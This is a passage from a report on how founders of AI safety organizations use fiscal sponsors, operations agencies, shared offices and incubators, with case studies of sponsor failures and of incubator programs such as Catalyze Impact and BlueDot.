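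In the same statement, Effective Ventures said it would release all its projects over one to two years. Robinson explains that most of the projects wanted to leave, and that separate organizations would no longer bear the consequences of each other's mistakes. The British charity has been slow to close. In February 2026, Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported that the charity's trustees expected to finish winding it down "in 2026 or beyond".

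Robinson does not conclude that projects should avoid sponsors, and some project leaders told him during the crisis that joining had still been a good choice. Effective Ventures now runs background checks on everyone who seems likely to give more than $50,000, but he doubts that these would have exposed FTX without expert financial audits. Founders can ask a sponsor how much of its money comes from its largest donor. They can also ask to be placed in a separate limited liability company, though that would do little to protect them from a scandal.

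### Sixteen days' notice

Open Collective Foundation, a US sponsor that mainly served community groups, closed while it could still pay its projects. It had more than 600 projects when it announced its dissolution on February 28, 2024. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Strode (2024) explained that the foundation had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to handle the growth. Its fees did not cover the cost of its services and software platform.

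The formal end date was December 31, ten months away, but Open Collective Foundation's email to projects set earlier deadlines. Projects could accept donations only until March 15, have employees only until June 30, and spend or transfer their money only until September 30. A project that applied for charity status on the day of the announcement might well have received it in time to collect its balance. But it would have been unable to raise money through the sponsor after 16 days or employ staff through it after four months.

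In October 2024, *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reported that many projects had formed their own charities or found new sponsors, and that many others had shut down. It gave no numbers for either group, so we can't say what share survived.

A longer notice period in the agreement would help, though a sponsor that is running out of money may not be able to honor it. Founders can also get to know a second sponsor before they need one, but moving still takes time, and the new sponsor may worry about inheriting old debts. Adler & Colvin's *Successor Liability in a Model A Fiscal Sponsorship* (2011) notes that the new sponsor can ask the project's leaders to cover such losses personally, which founders with modest savings should be reluctant to accept.

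### When the money is gone

Janine Spruill runs Lil' Filmmakers, a youth media project in Philadelphia. In August 2025 she believed her sponsor, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers, was holding $170,000 for her. Then it failed to pay her staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank* (2025) traced the missed payment to the sponsor's years of using one project's money to pay another's bills. The sponsor also let projects draw checks on money they did not have, and sent out balance statements that were wrong or out of date. When a new chief executive took over that August, he froze all outgoing payments to find out what was left.

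The sponsorship program closed on December 31, 2025. WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* reports that a financial review found 24 active projects had lost $426,081. The projects' own campaign puts the losses at $719,812 across 62 organizations. The review's figure averages less than $18,000 per project, but the harm was uneven. Ones Up, a careers program for teenagers with a budget of roughly $800,000, closed permanently.

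When a sponsor fails, its projects depend largely on donations to recover their money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a plan for a relief fund that would pay projects in proportion to their losses. It was modeled on a fund in San Francisco, where local philanthropists raised millions after another sponsor failed. The Philadelphia sponsor's chief executive could not tell WHYY when the money would arrive.

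The International Humanities Center, a California sponsor of over 200 projects, admitted in December 2011 that it was insolvent. By then, about $1 million of the projects' money had disappeared. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) found warning signs in the center's tax returns and audits. At the start of 2008, its unrestricted net assets, meaning what a charity has left for its own use after its debts and restricted funds, were minus $300,000. That suggests it had already spent money that belonged to its projects. At the end of 2009, it had about $456,000 in cash and savings against $1.55 million in restricted funds. Some of those funds may have been grants that donors had promised but not yet paid, but the gap should have prompted questions.

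Founders can make the same comparison before they sign, using a sponsor's audited accounts and its Form 990. The main problem is that the figures may be out of date. When Nonprofit Quarterly looked in early 2012, the latest return it could find was for 2009. Founders can also check how fast the sponsor has grown. The Philadelphia sponsor's revenue rose from $774,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023, and all four of the troubled sponsors described here had outgrown their financial controls or administrative systems. If new AI money arrives as quickly as some funders expect, the sponsors of AI safety projects could face similar strain.

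A separate bank account that the founders can view online would be better than a monthly statement, because they would see the real balance. Sponsors with many small projects may refuse, since one pooled account is easier to run. Money in a separate account would still belong to the sponsor. In some places the restrictions on a gift protect it from the sponsor's creditors, but they don't help recover money the sponsor has already spent. Placing new grants with a second sponsor limits the possible loss, but it means dealing with two sets of rules and two sets of accounts.

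These failures seem to be uncommon. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told the Inquirer that sponsors run into financial trouble much less often because they tend to have strong controls. For most founders, a sponsor's caution will probably be a more common problem than its bankruptcy.

### Politics and public criticism

The ban on charities supporting or opposing candidates also covers sponsored projects. Northeastern University School of Law points out that a sponsor could lose its tax exemption over a serious breach. That would hurt every other project the sponsor houses. A project lead can still campaign for a candidate as a private citizen, as long as they don't use the project's name, money or working hours.

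Under comprehensive sponsorship, all the projects also share the sponsor's limit on lobbying. A US charity can choose a formula that sets its annual lobbying limit at 20% of the first $500,000 of its charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. Ten independent charities that each spend $500,000 a year could therefore each spend $100,000 on lobbying. If the same ten were projects of one sponsor with no other spending, they would share a limit of $400,000, or $40,000 each. One project that campaigned hard for an AI bill could use up most of the $400,000.

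Many AI policy groups do mostly nonpartisan research and will never come near the lobbying spending limit. Groups that might can ask the sponsor to reserve part of its limit for them. Founders who mainly want to lobby may need a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit with no such limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts and many foundations will be reluctant to fund it.

A sponsor's legal worries can also limit what its projects say publicly. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures required staff and board members to get central approval for any public statement about it. It relaxed the rules in late December 2022 and again in February 2023, but still required approval for comments on its own relationship with FTX. Robinson says that only some projects wanted to speak, but all of them would have shared the cost of a lawsuit. He is unsure whether the strict policy was a mistake, because it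 may have prevented undeserved lawsuits but also damaged trust and made it harder for people in the effective altruism community to understand what had happened.

An AI safety project that criticizes a large AI company could face the same problem. A sponsor that also sponsors a dozen less outspoken projects has good reason to have a lawyer read the draft first, and perhaps to ask for changes. The sponsor's reputation can also limit fundraising. Effective Ventures keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept, and at least one of its projects decided not to approach a donor because of the new checks.

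Before joining, founders can ask to see a sponsor's rules on publications, donors and legal risk. Effective Ventures had never told its projects how much risk it was willing to take, so they had little guidance. Written rules would have helped, but probably only partly, since Effective Ventures wrote its strictest ones after the crisis had begun.

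## What do operations agencies and shared offices do?

An operations agency does some of the same work as a sponsor but leaves the client in charge. The client keeps its own legal entity, board and bank account, receives donations directly, and buys help with particular tasks. It also keeps the liability, so if an agency pays the payroll taxes late, the tax authority will normally pursue the client, which then has to take the matter up with the agency. But founders who dislike the service can leave without asking anyone to release their grant or staff.

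The arrangement suits an organization that has left a fiscal sponsor or never had one. It is of little use to founders who have no legal entity, unless they want help creating one.

### Impact Ops

Three people who had worked on operations at Effective Ventures started Impact Ops in April 2023. Early clients included Giving What We Can, the AI testing organization METR, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. After two years Impact Ops had 11 staff and sold six services, mostly to nonprofits.

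| Service | What the client buys | Count after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | budgets, bookkeeping, reports | 25+ organizations |
| Recruitment | finding and assessing candidates | 80+ hiring rounds |
| Entity setup | registration and the systems a new entity needs | 15+ projects |
| Due diligence | background checks on donors, grantees and partners | 80+ subjects |
| Operations audit | a report on what to improve | 4 audits |
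| Systems | databases and other software | 22 systems |

Clients most often ask for finance, recruitment and entity setup.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had complicated books and wanted a simple view of them. Impact Ops reorganized the accounting, took over the daily bookkeeping, and built dashboards that show the balance and runway of each fund. Such dashboards are useful to any charity with several restricted funds. According to a June 2026 list of vacancies by Musyimi, Impact Ops' finance associates do the routine work of recording transactions, matching them to bank statements, paying suppliers, coordinating payroll and preparing reports.

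Impact Ops ran a hiring round for a policy specialist, an executive assistant and an operations manager at the Simon Institute, a Geneva nonprofit that works on international AI governance. In this kind of work, Impact Ops staff design the process with the client's hiring manager, look for candidates and contact them. The stages may be similar to those in the agency's own hiring: an application, a short call, an interview, a paid day of trial work, and references. Impact Ops says the round gave the Simon Institute one good new team member and took little of the institute's time, so it is unclear whether the round filled all three jobs.

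Setting up an American entity involves the longest list of tasks, which Impact Ops' *Operations Specialist (US)*, a 2026 job advertisement, describes. The specialist incorporates the organization, gets it a tax number, applies for charity status, and arranges a registered agent, the person or firm that receives its legal papers. The specialist then handles state registrations, including those that many states require before a charity can ask their residents for donations, and works with the finance team to set up banking, spending controls, accounting software and payroll. After that, the specialist handles annual filings. When Giving What We Can left its fiscal sponsor, Impact Ops also got the charity's British entity a license to sponsor visas and arranged an employer of record for staff in other countries.

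The typical client is bigger than a project with one seed grant. After two years, Impact Ops reported that its clients typically had a budget of about $1 million a year and about ten staff, and that the smallest budget was $300,000. About half the clients had operated for three years or less, and most had money from a major donor. The founders in California and Brazil would just about fit this range, but the two with $150,000 would have a smaller budget than any client it described. The agency also turns away organizations whose plans it finds unconvincing, so if its clients later do well, some of that will be a selection effect.

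Many of the clients work on global catastrophic risks such as AI and pandemics, but Impact Ops says that most do not. In 2025 it reported more than 50 active clients and gave the same figure for all the clients it had supported since its founding. Both figures can be right only if almost no clients had left. In June 2026 Musyimi put the number at about 40, so some clients may have left or the earlier count may have been too high. AI safety seems to make up much of the current work, since three of the five clients the agency was then hiring for work on AI. The agency was also looking for a recruiter to specialize in AI safety.

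### A part-time operations chief

WorkStream Nonprofit is less well known in AI safety and serves nonprofits of all kinds. It offers bookkeeping from $500 a month and executive assistants from $800. For $2,800, an organization can send up to two people through a six-month course in which six nonprofits build their basic systems. The first two consulting sessions are free.

WorkStream Nonprofit differs from Impact Ops mainly in also providing a "fractional" chief operating officer, a senior manager who works part-time for several organizations. WorkStream's founder filled this role at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, during a change of staff. According to the center's testimonial, she kept finance and hiring on track, dealt with difficult personnel problems, and helped recruit five people, including a permanent chief operating officer.

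A colleague who helps run one of WorkStream's free programs, and who admits to being biased, was surprised that grantmakers don't provide more operations support themselves. Investors often help the companies they fund with hiring and accounting, or refer them to someone who can. Grantmakers want accurate reports and complain that hiring is slow, yet they seem to leave both to the founders.

### Which tasks can organizations share?

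Bookkeeping, payroll and legal compliance are easy to share because they are much the same for every organization and no small organization needs them full-time. The rules on withholding tax, for example, don't depend on a charity's mission. If ten charities each need two days of bookkeeping a month, one bookkeeper can serve them all, and will see unusual problems ten times as often as a bookkeeper with one client.

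The saving can be large for a small team. WorkStream Nonprofit's cheapest bookkeeping package costs $6,000 a year, while Musyimi lists a full-time finance associate at £42,000 to £48,000. For the two founders who spend $16,000 a month, the package would add $500 a month and shorten nine months of runway by about eight days. A founder would probably lose more than eight days by doing the books.

Agencies also have an advantage in compliance work. Most founders apply for charity status only once, so an agency that has done it many times should know better where applications get stuck. A reader of Impact Ops' launch announcement argued more generally that a central team builds up expertise and has enough work to make improving its methods worthwhile. After two years, Impact Ops reported that this had happened and that repeating similar work across clients had made it more efficient. It has not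 published the hours saved or the mistakes avoided, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Management is hard to share between organizations. A manager has to know what each person is working on, notice when someone is struggling, and have the authority to change the plan. Someone who manages five organizations, one day a week each, will often be working at a different one when a problem starts.

Fundraising is hard to share because a funder that backs a young organization is mostly backing its founders, and wants to question the people who will do the work. An agency with several clients applying to the same foundation would also be helping them compete with each other. The agency can supply the budget and the accounts, but the founders have to make the case for funding. They also have to set the strategy, because it depends on judging what research is worth doing, and they stand to lose their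 organization if they judge wrongly, while the agency would lose only a client.

None of the three is among Impact Ops's six services. An agency can do part of the hiring by advertising a job, screening the applicants and scheduling the trials, but it can't decide what the organization needs next or whether the founders will get on with the person. Similarly, an agency can do the clerical parts of personnel work, but the founder still has to tell a researcher that their work isn't good enough. Impact Ops originally planned to sell personnel work, then changed its plans in 2024 after learning what clients would buy. By 2026, it was again advertising for someone to do the clerical parts, which were handling new starters, leavers, benefits and employment policies.

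WorkStream's part-time chief handles operations and leaves the research to others, so the role is not the exception it appears to be. It also seems to work best for a limited period, as at the Center for AI Safety.

AI tools could weaken the case for pooling operations. Impact Ops has had some success with them in accounting and expects the same in recruitment. If software does most of the bookkeeping, a two-person team may be able to handle its own accounts, though someone would still have to check for errors such as a restricted grant recorded in the wrong fund.

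### Shared offices

Office space is also easy to share. Twenty teams of two can together rent a meeting room for 50 people or employ someone to order lunch, which wouldn't make sense for one team alone. In AI safety, the offices also select their tenants, so founders apply to work near the other tenants as well as to get a desk. Constellation combines its residency for founders with a shared building in Berkeley.

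The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a British charity, opened its office in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues write in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that LISA judges applicants on their fit with its mission, their research ability and how well they would get on with the others. Individual residents mostly need a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, which could exclude a founder from another field, however good the idea. LISA's *Membership overview* describes a visiting membership for people who normally work elsewhere. Member organizations can reserve desks and, if there is room, private offices, and can hold their own events and training programs in the building.

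FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley, belongs to the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI. It opened in March 2023 and soon had about 30 members, mostly from four organizations. It was then looking for one to three more organizations and a few individuals, to reach 40 to 50 people.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, runs "nodes" in San Francisco and Berlin. *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call for proposals that closed on October 31, 2026, offered workspace, computing and grants in any combination. Foresight gave strong priority to people who would use the workspace in person, and would consider applications for money alone only in exceptional cases. The subjects ranged well beyond safety, to nanotechnology and whole-brain emulation. Companies could apply if they explained why they needed a grant.

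| Office | What it supplies | Price | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, London | desks at all hours, meeting rooms, meals, talks, help with immigration | short visits free, longer stays at varying rates | early 2025: Apollo Research, BlueDot, six programs, researchers affiliated with 50+ other organizations |
| FAR Labs, Berkeley | desks, meeting rooms, 50-person event space, lunch and dinner, seminars | free for up to four weeks, then a rate that covers operating costs | 2023: about 30 people |
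| Foresight nodes, San Francisco and Berlin | desks, computing, grants of typically $30,000–$100,000 | no rent given | not stated |

These counts are not comparable. LISA counts affiliations to get its figure of more than 50, so a single researcher who works remotely for a university adds one to the total. Far fewer organizations have a real base in the building.

None of the three publishes a full price list. FAR.AI's *Programs* describes the free visits and the principle behind longer memberships. FAR Labs initially operated at cost or a slight loss and wanted its members to cover all its expenses. LISA has relied more on donors. Fox and colleagues invite good researchers to get in touch even if they can't pay.

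Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, has covered much of the difference. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 in March 2025 and an earlier one of £563,600, both for general support. Open Philanthropy also gave £640,000 over two years for the co-working space, bringing the total to almost £2.5 million. TechRound reports that a serviced desk in King's Cross, one of London's most expensive office districts, averaged about £900 a month in the second quarter of 2026. At that price, the co-working grant's £320,000 a year would rent about 30 desks. The comparison is rough because LISA is in a different part of London and also provides food, runs events and employs staff.

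The subsidy helps small teams but can make them more dependent on one funder. An organization with a Coefficient Giving grant and a subsidized desk at LISA relies on the same foundation for its salaries and part of its rent.

LISA's residents praise it warmly, as one would expect. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, one member is grateful that someone else organizes the food and office equipment. Henry Sleight, writing for the research training program MATS, says that one of its rounds could not have happened without LISA. Several participants found collaborators in the building, and one took a job at a member organization. Sleight also sat on LISA's advisory board, so this is an insider's opinion, but the job and the collaborations are results a shared office should produce.

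### Twenty meters

Neighbors' effects on each other are hard to measure because people who choose to sit together usually have something in common already. To avoid this problem, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied a large American technology hub where start-ups did not choose their neighbors. When a room came free, the managers gave it to a start-up from the waiting list. The data covered 251 start-ups over 30 months, from August 2014 to January 2017, and 10,840 pairs that shared a floor. Start-ups in nearby rooms were no more alike than those in distant ones, as expected if the managers were not matching them.

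The researchers measured influence by tracking when a start-up adopted website software that another already used, such as tools that track errors or visitors. Their data came from a database that recorded each start-up's tools week by week. A start-up was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool the other used if the other was within 20 meters' walk. Beyond 20 meters, a neighbor on the same floor had no more influence than a start-up on a different floor. When the researchers assigned closeness at random 1,000 times, only two of the runs produced a larger effect than the real one.

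*Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that start-ups 21 to 30 meters apart also influenced each other, by a little over 4 percentage points, but only if they shared a kitchen or other common area.

Being close mattered most for start-ups that were otherwise unlike each other. The effect was 3.7 points for pairs in different markets, but only about 1.4 for pairs in the same industry or with the same kind of customer. In check-in records from a weekly lunch that drew about 250 people, Roche and colleagues also found that close neighbors were more likely to attend the same lunches and to stand near each other in line. Start-ups that were unlike each other mixed less, but learned the most from each other when they did.

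This suggests that seating matters in an AI safety office. Two founders who join a building of 100 people will probably learn mainly from the few teams around them, so it may help to seat a policy group near the engineers, with a kitchen between them. The daily meals at LISA and FAR Labs look like a sensible expense. But these offices admit people who share a mission and often a funder. If that makes them more alike than the start-ups in the American hub, sitting close together may help them less.

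The study can't show whether founders should join a shared office, because it only compares near and far neighbors within one building. It also doesn't measure survival. About 35% of the start-ups closed or left each year, for reasons that ranged from failure to outgrowing the space. Copying a neighbor's software doesn't prove that the software was better. In research, the same habit could lead everyone on a floor to adopt one mistaken idea, and Fox and colleagues list groupthink among the things LISA has to guard against.

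Roche and colleagues found that start-ups with a moderately varied set of neighbors were the most likely to raise a first investment round or more than $1 million, but only if they went to the lunches. Founders weren't randomly assigned to the lunches, and those who chose to join 250 people for lunch on a Friday may also be good at meeting investors. The evidence also comes from web businesses about ten years ago, whose founders could ask a neighbor which error tracker to use and get a useful answer in five minutes. It is uncertain whether advice on a research agenda is as easy to share, but founders near Berkeley can spend four weeks at FAR Labs for free and see whom they end up talking to.

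## How do incubators help founders start organizations?

An incubator can help someone who has a good job, no co-founder and only a rough idea of what AI safety needs, while a shared office is more useful to people who already have a project. Most applicants never start an organization, and ideally they find out that they won't before they quit their jobs.

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that incubates AI safety organizations, modeled its plans on Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for charities in other fields. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot from November 2024 to February 2025.

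### Recruitment and selection

Advertising doesn't seem to reach founders well. In late November 2026, AI Safety Founders, a community for people starting organizations in the field, learned that it had funding and gave itself about a week to launch a two-week co-founding sprint in San Francisco. The organizers advertised it everywhere they could and got five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam, according to keesbrinkmans (2026), in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*. Emails to selected people worked much better and brought in the most capable participants. Within days the sprint had 30 people, and the organizers were turning away others they would have liked to take. It was due to begin on December 3, so it is too early to know whether any pairs will last.

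BlueDot Impact relies partly on referrals for its *Incubator Week* and offers $2,000 for each referred person who gets in. Catalyze Impact ran dinners and question sessions with founders, and had about 130 expressions of interest before it opened applications.

Over 200 people applied to Catalyze Impact, which wanted technical researchers and engineers, people with operational or business experience, and people with some of both. Applicants had to have a preliminary plan for a research organization or be willing to join someone who had one. The original proposal called for a panel of experts with differing opinions to judge from the plans whether each organization had a clear path to impact and could grow.

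Most applicants drop out at this point. Eleven organizations took part in the pilot's final cohort, so even if each had two founders, only about one in nine applicants got that far. Applying gave the others a reason to write down their plans, but they received little else.

Incubators may also turn away people who would make good founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, notes that incubators and funders want founders with credibility. In AI safety, people usually earn that credibility through research fellowships, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants. An incubator may therefore reject a good manager who has never done research, without anyone having assessed how well they manage.

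### Choosing a problem

Catalyze expected at least some participants to arrive with an idea. BlueDot tells applicants they need to know the field but don't need an idea. Participants in its Incubator Week write threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause serious harm, and then test possible remedies with experts and each other.

In the first run, in autumn 2025, seven participants wrote six documents on subjects from data center security to crisis simulations. They started from a "kill chain", the series of steps that leads to a disaster, and looked for a step they could block. BlueDot Impact describes one participant who had a first thought on Tuesday and a compelling pitch by Friday. That is impressive, but three days leaves little time to find out who has already tried the idea and why they stopped.

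GovAI, an AI policy research organization, hires founders for a year and publishes a list of organizations it would like to see. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) suggests, for example, a group that would place security engineers in hospitals and water systems, which often know what protection they need but can't afford the staff to install it. Another would use publicly available data to investigate AI misuse. Founders can propose something else, and GovAI encourages them to change their plans where it makes sense.

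Coefficient Giving sometimes chooses a project before it has a founder, an approach its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) calls "active grantmaking". Staff work out what a missing organization should do, search for someone to run it, and persuade that person to take the money. This takes far more staff time than reading applications. The gaps Coefficient Giving wanted to fill included tools for detecting dangerous AI behavior in real use and technology for checking whether countries are keeping to AI treaties.

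Two incubators, Halcyon Futures and the Future of Life Foundation, also look for leaders to take on projects that the incubators think are needed. Halcyon, which sponsored BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon*, says in the event's listing that it searches in business, policy and academia. *Founder Toolkit* credits it with helping to launch Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and the research organization Transluce. The Future of Life Foundation helps start organizations that steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks.

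A founder recruited this way gets a considered plan and probably a sympathetic funder. But the founder may not understand someone else's plan well enough to change it when it goes wrong. Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this by reshaping each project around the founder's strengths and views.

Some founders should give up at this stage. GovAI accepts a deliberate decision not to launch as a good result, and its residents can be honest about a weak idea because they have a salary for the year. Someone living on a first seed grant has more reason to keep going with one.

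### Finding and testing a co-founder

Many researchers who want to start an organization have never run anything. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, gave this as a reason for supporting Catalyze Impact with a small grant. According to Catalyze's funding page, he had seen a lot of interest in founding organizations among MATS researchers, but most had no business experience and knew few suitable co-founders.

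Bringing capable people together is not enough to produce co-founders. BlueDot Impact's goal for the first week was to form at least one pair, but by the end of the first day it could see that none of the seven participants would start anything together. They were all capable, but BlueDot had originally invited them to a course and had not selected them for how well they might fit together. It decided to look for existing pairs instead.

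Incubator Week now asks applicants to bring a friend, colleague or early co-founder. BlueDot Impact argues that most people have probably already met the right co-founder, and that inviting someone to try a week is easier than asking them to found an organization. This approach suits people with many contacts in the field better than newcomers, who can use BlueDot's matching database but still have to form a partnership before arriving. BlueDot occasionally accepts outstanding people who apply alone.

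Matching events are quicker. *AI Safety Co-Founder Matching*, an event in San Francisco, gave people two minutes with each potential co-founder. A later event by AI Safety Founders drew about 50 people and grouped them by the problem they were working on. In two minutes, a founder can learn what someone works on, but not how they handle a missed deadline or a disagreement about money.

A longer trial in 2022 shows how many candidates it can take to find co-founders. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, was looking for people to start an organization that would supply better human data for AI alignment research. Six of those interested organized their own matching process. *Learning from matching co-founders* reports that the process took seven weeks and several steps, and left two potential co-founders exploring the idea in detail.

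Catalyze Impact built a similar trial into its pilot. In November and December 2024, participants worked together online on short projects while developing their plans for research organizations. At the end, they had to decide whether to commit to a co-founder and go to London, and Catalyze judged whether each pair was ready. A founder could therefore try working with others for several weeks and leave without having moved to another country. Catalyze originally aimed for three in five participants to find a co-founder with whom they still worked four months after the program.

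Sometimes an existing organization pays for the trial. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports effective altruism groups, employed Agustín Covarrubias to work on a project for university AI safety groups, then advertised for a co-founder to help turn it into a separate organization. CEA would pay for the work until late July, and the co-founder would commit only if the project got funding. Covarrubias went on to Kairos, which supports university groups and trains newcomers to the field.

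Working together for weeks is probably a better test of cofounder fit than an evening of introductions, though no one has compared the methods directly. BlueDot can use a shorter trial because its pairs already know each other.

### From a first product to a seed grant

The pairs that Catalyze approved spent January 2025 in London, working from the LISA offices. They could ask for a stipend, book time with mentors and advisers, and meet people from other AI safety organizations. They also began building something, both to test their idea and to show funders.

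Wiser Human, one of the teams, studies and demonstrates how AI agents could cause harm. Its co-founder Francesca Gomez told Catalyze Impact that weekly sessions with mentors had sharpened the team's thinking, and that the team later used materials from the program to support larger grant applications. For founders with only a few months of funding, a demonstration they can finish in four weeks may be more useful than a better study that takes six months.

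Founders next pitch for funding. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* describes a circle of donors who can each give at least $15,000 a year and who consider three to six nonprofit proposals per round. They were expected to meet about twice a year. Members can choose grants themselves or leave the decision to experts. A separate investor network considers companies. Catalyze timed the first round for early February 2025, just after the London phase.

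Catalyze thought that $50,000 to $300,000 from the circle could start a new organization, but the circle's members don't have to give anything. Among the three organizations whose results Catalyze chose to highlight, early support from the circle ranged from $15,000 to nearly $190,000. A $15,000 grant would not cover one month's costs for the founders who spend $16,000 a month. Even a team with a good partner and a promising demonstration can drop out at this stage for lack of money.

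BlueDot can fund founders faster because the people who run Incubator Week also control the grant. They can give a successful pair up to $200,000 within two weeks of the pitch. GovAI's residents have less need to worry about funding, since the post comes with about $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders.

Founders receive less help once a program ends, which is often when they start hiring and need payroll. GovAI offers to help arrange a fiscal sponsor for a new nonprofit and to introduce its founders to funders. Selected members of the Generator Residency, a program for generalists in Berkeley, can continue their projects for another three months with a stipend, housing and office access. Kairos and Constellation, which run the residency, also help residents turn projects into organizations or pass them to existing ones. Handing over a project can be a good result for someone who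 has built something useful but doesn't want to manage it for years.

### Catalyze changes its approach

Catalyze Impact originally proposed a larger pilot, with three months of support for up to 20 people, two of those months in London, at a cost of $635,000. Almost half of the budget was for participants' housing and stipends. Catalyze said it would try a reduced version if it raised at least $260,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and was preparing what it called an adjusted version, which ended up spending more time online and less in London. Catalyze had warned that saving money this way would make it harder to judge whether co-founders were a good fit.

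Kidd had recommended starting small anyway, to test the quality of the founders before investing in a large program. He also worried that Catalyze's leaders had limited experience founding organizations, that the field might not have enough senior researchers to lead new ones, and that some projects could make AI more powerful instead of safer. He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and sat on the board of LISA, where Catalyze wanted to hold the program. He gave money partly because he saw no one else planning an incubator for the field.

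Participants rated the pilot highly. At the end of the online phase, 66% said their time in it was at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing, and 85% said so after London. Part of the increase may be a selection effect, because people had to find a co-founder and pass Catalyze's assessment to reach London. Participants also estimated that the program had saved them about 11 months on average. The time saved is hard to estimate, and people who have just found a co-founder and a funder are likely to overestimate it.

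In September 2025 Catalyze Impact announced that it would run several programs a year from 2026, and advertised for people to lead the program and recruit founders. By March 2026, however, Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, a stored copy of Catalyze's own page, said that Catalyze was focusing on "highly customized" individual support. It helps each founder choose a direction, introduces them to possible partners and mentors, pays them a stipend and connects them with funders. By then Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations, only about four more than in the pilot.

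Individual support suits founders who can't wait for the next cohort or already have a partner. Catalyze can also spend its time on the problem holding a founder back, instead of taking everyone through the same workshops. But founders don't get the weeks a cohort would give them to try out different partners, because that requires a group of people who are all free at the same time. An introduction can replace a matching event, but the two people then have to organize their own trial.

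### Programs by stage

A person who wants to start something but has no project might apply to the Generator Residency. It first ran from June to August 2026, with 27 residents who pitched and carried out their own projects. Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes projects such as a workshop for professionals considering a move into AI safety, a course for new managers, and a shared directory of promising candidates. One resident worked as chief of staff to the founder of a new organization. Most of these projects are not close to being organizations, and the program aims to place most job-seekers in existing ones.

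People in the field place Generator at different stages. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists it with programs for people doing their first mentored project, a level below Catalyze and Incubator Week. Gen Stream, a London program for generalists earlier in their careers, calls Generator "mid-to-late-stage". What the program offers probably matters more to an applicant than its label.

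Kairos, which has new funding from Coefficient Giving, is also planning an incubator, Kairos Labs, for early 2027. It thinks existing incubators leave a gap for nontechnical projects whose founders already know the field well and care about its aims. It promises very hands-on support and wants to make new nonprofit projects much easier to run. If this support includes payroll and accounts, Kairos Labs would offer something most of the other programs don't.

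| Program | Length | Stage | Money | Equity | Back-office help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Founders' sprint | 2 weeks | looking for a co-founder | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| BlueDot's Incubator Week | 5 days | a pair; no idea needed | expenses; grant of up to $200,000 | not stated | not stated |
| Generator Residency | 3 months, sometimes 6 | individuals with or without a project | stipend, housing, project budget | not stated | office space |
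| Catalyze's pilot | about 3 months | people with a plan, or willing to join one | stipend on request; pitch to donors and investors | not stated | advice from mentors |
| GovAI's residency | 12 months | one founder, still testing ideas | salary; about $150,000 in seed funding | none | help finding a fiscal sponsor |
| Seldon Lab | 12 weeks | companies before their first main investment | not stated | not stated | not stated |
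| Constellation Founders Residency | 6 months | founders with a tested plan | none | none | none |
| Kairos Labs | not stated; from early 2027 | nontechnical projects, founders who know the field | not stated | not stated | "very hands-on support" |

Equity, a share in the ownership of a company, matters only to founders who choose a for-profit form, because a nonprofit has no shares to give. For-profit founders can also apply to programs meant for companies. *Founder Toolkit* lists Seldon Lab, in San Francisco, and def/acc, a program at the company builder Entrepreneur First for technology that defends against risks. The investment firm Fifty Years runs 5050, which teaches scientists and engineers to start companies. According to Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future*, 5050 has helped launch 78 companies across all fields. Founders should ask each program what share it takes and compare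 that with a grant that takes no equity.

*Hacking away at p(doom)*, written by two interns at Entrepreneur First, argues that AI safety makes too little use of companies. A business that sells a useful safety product can grow without waiting for a grantmaker, but its customers decide what it sells. One critic, replying to Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), predicted that many young founders would end up making training tasks for large AI companies, which could speed up the technology they had meant to make safer. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted AI safety. However, one of the alumni successes GovAI presents is a company that builds both safety tests and training environments for leading AI labs. The two sides may disagree more about whether such companies do any harm than about how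 common they are.

### What is in short supply?

The programs look so different partly because their organizers disagree about what the field lacks. The earliest argument was that it had too few jobs. Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, wrote that Apollo Research, which he co-founded, had many more good applicants than it could hire. If existing organizations can't employ all the capable people who want to work on AI safety, the field needs more employers. Catalyze gave much the same reason for its pilot, which it designed to turn researchers into founders of research organizations.

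A commenter on Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program* liked the idea but argued that starting many safety organizations wouldn't necessarily lead the world to handle AI well, even though a world that did would probably have many more of them. Some new organizations could waste good people's time on poor plans. Catalyze itself thought it fairly likely that a significant share of the organizations it incubated would not have a big impact.

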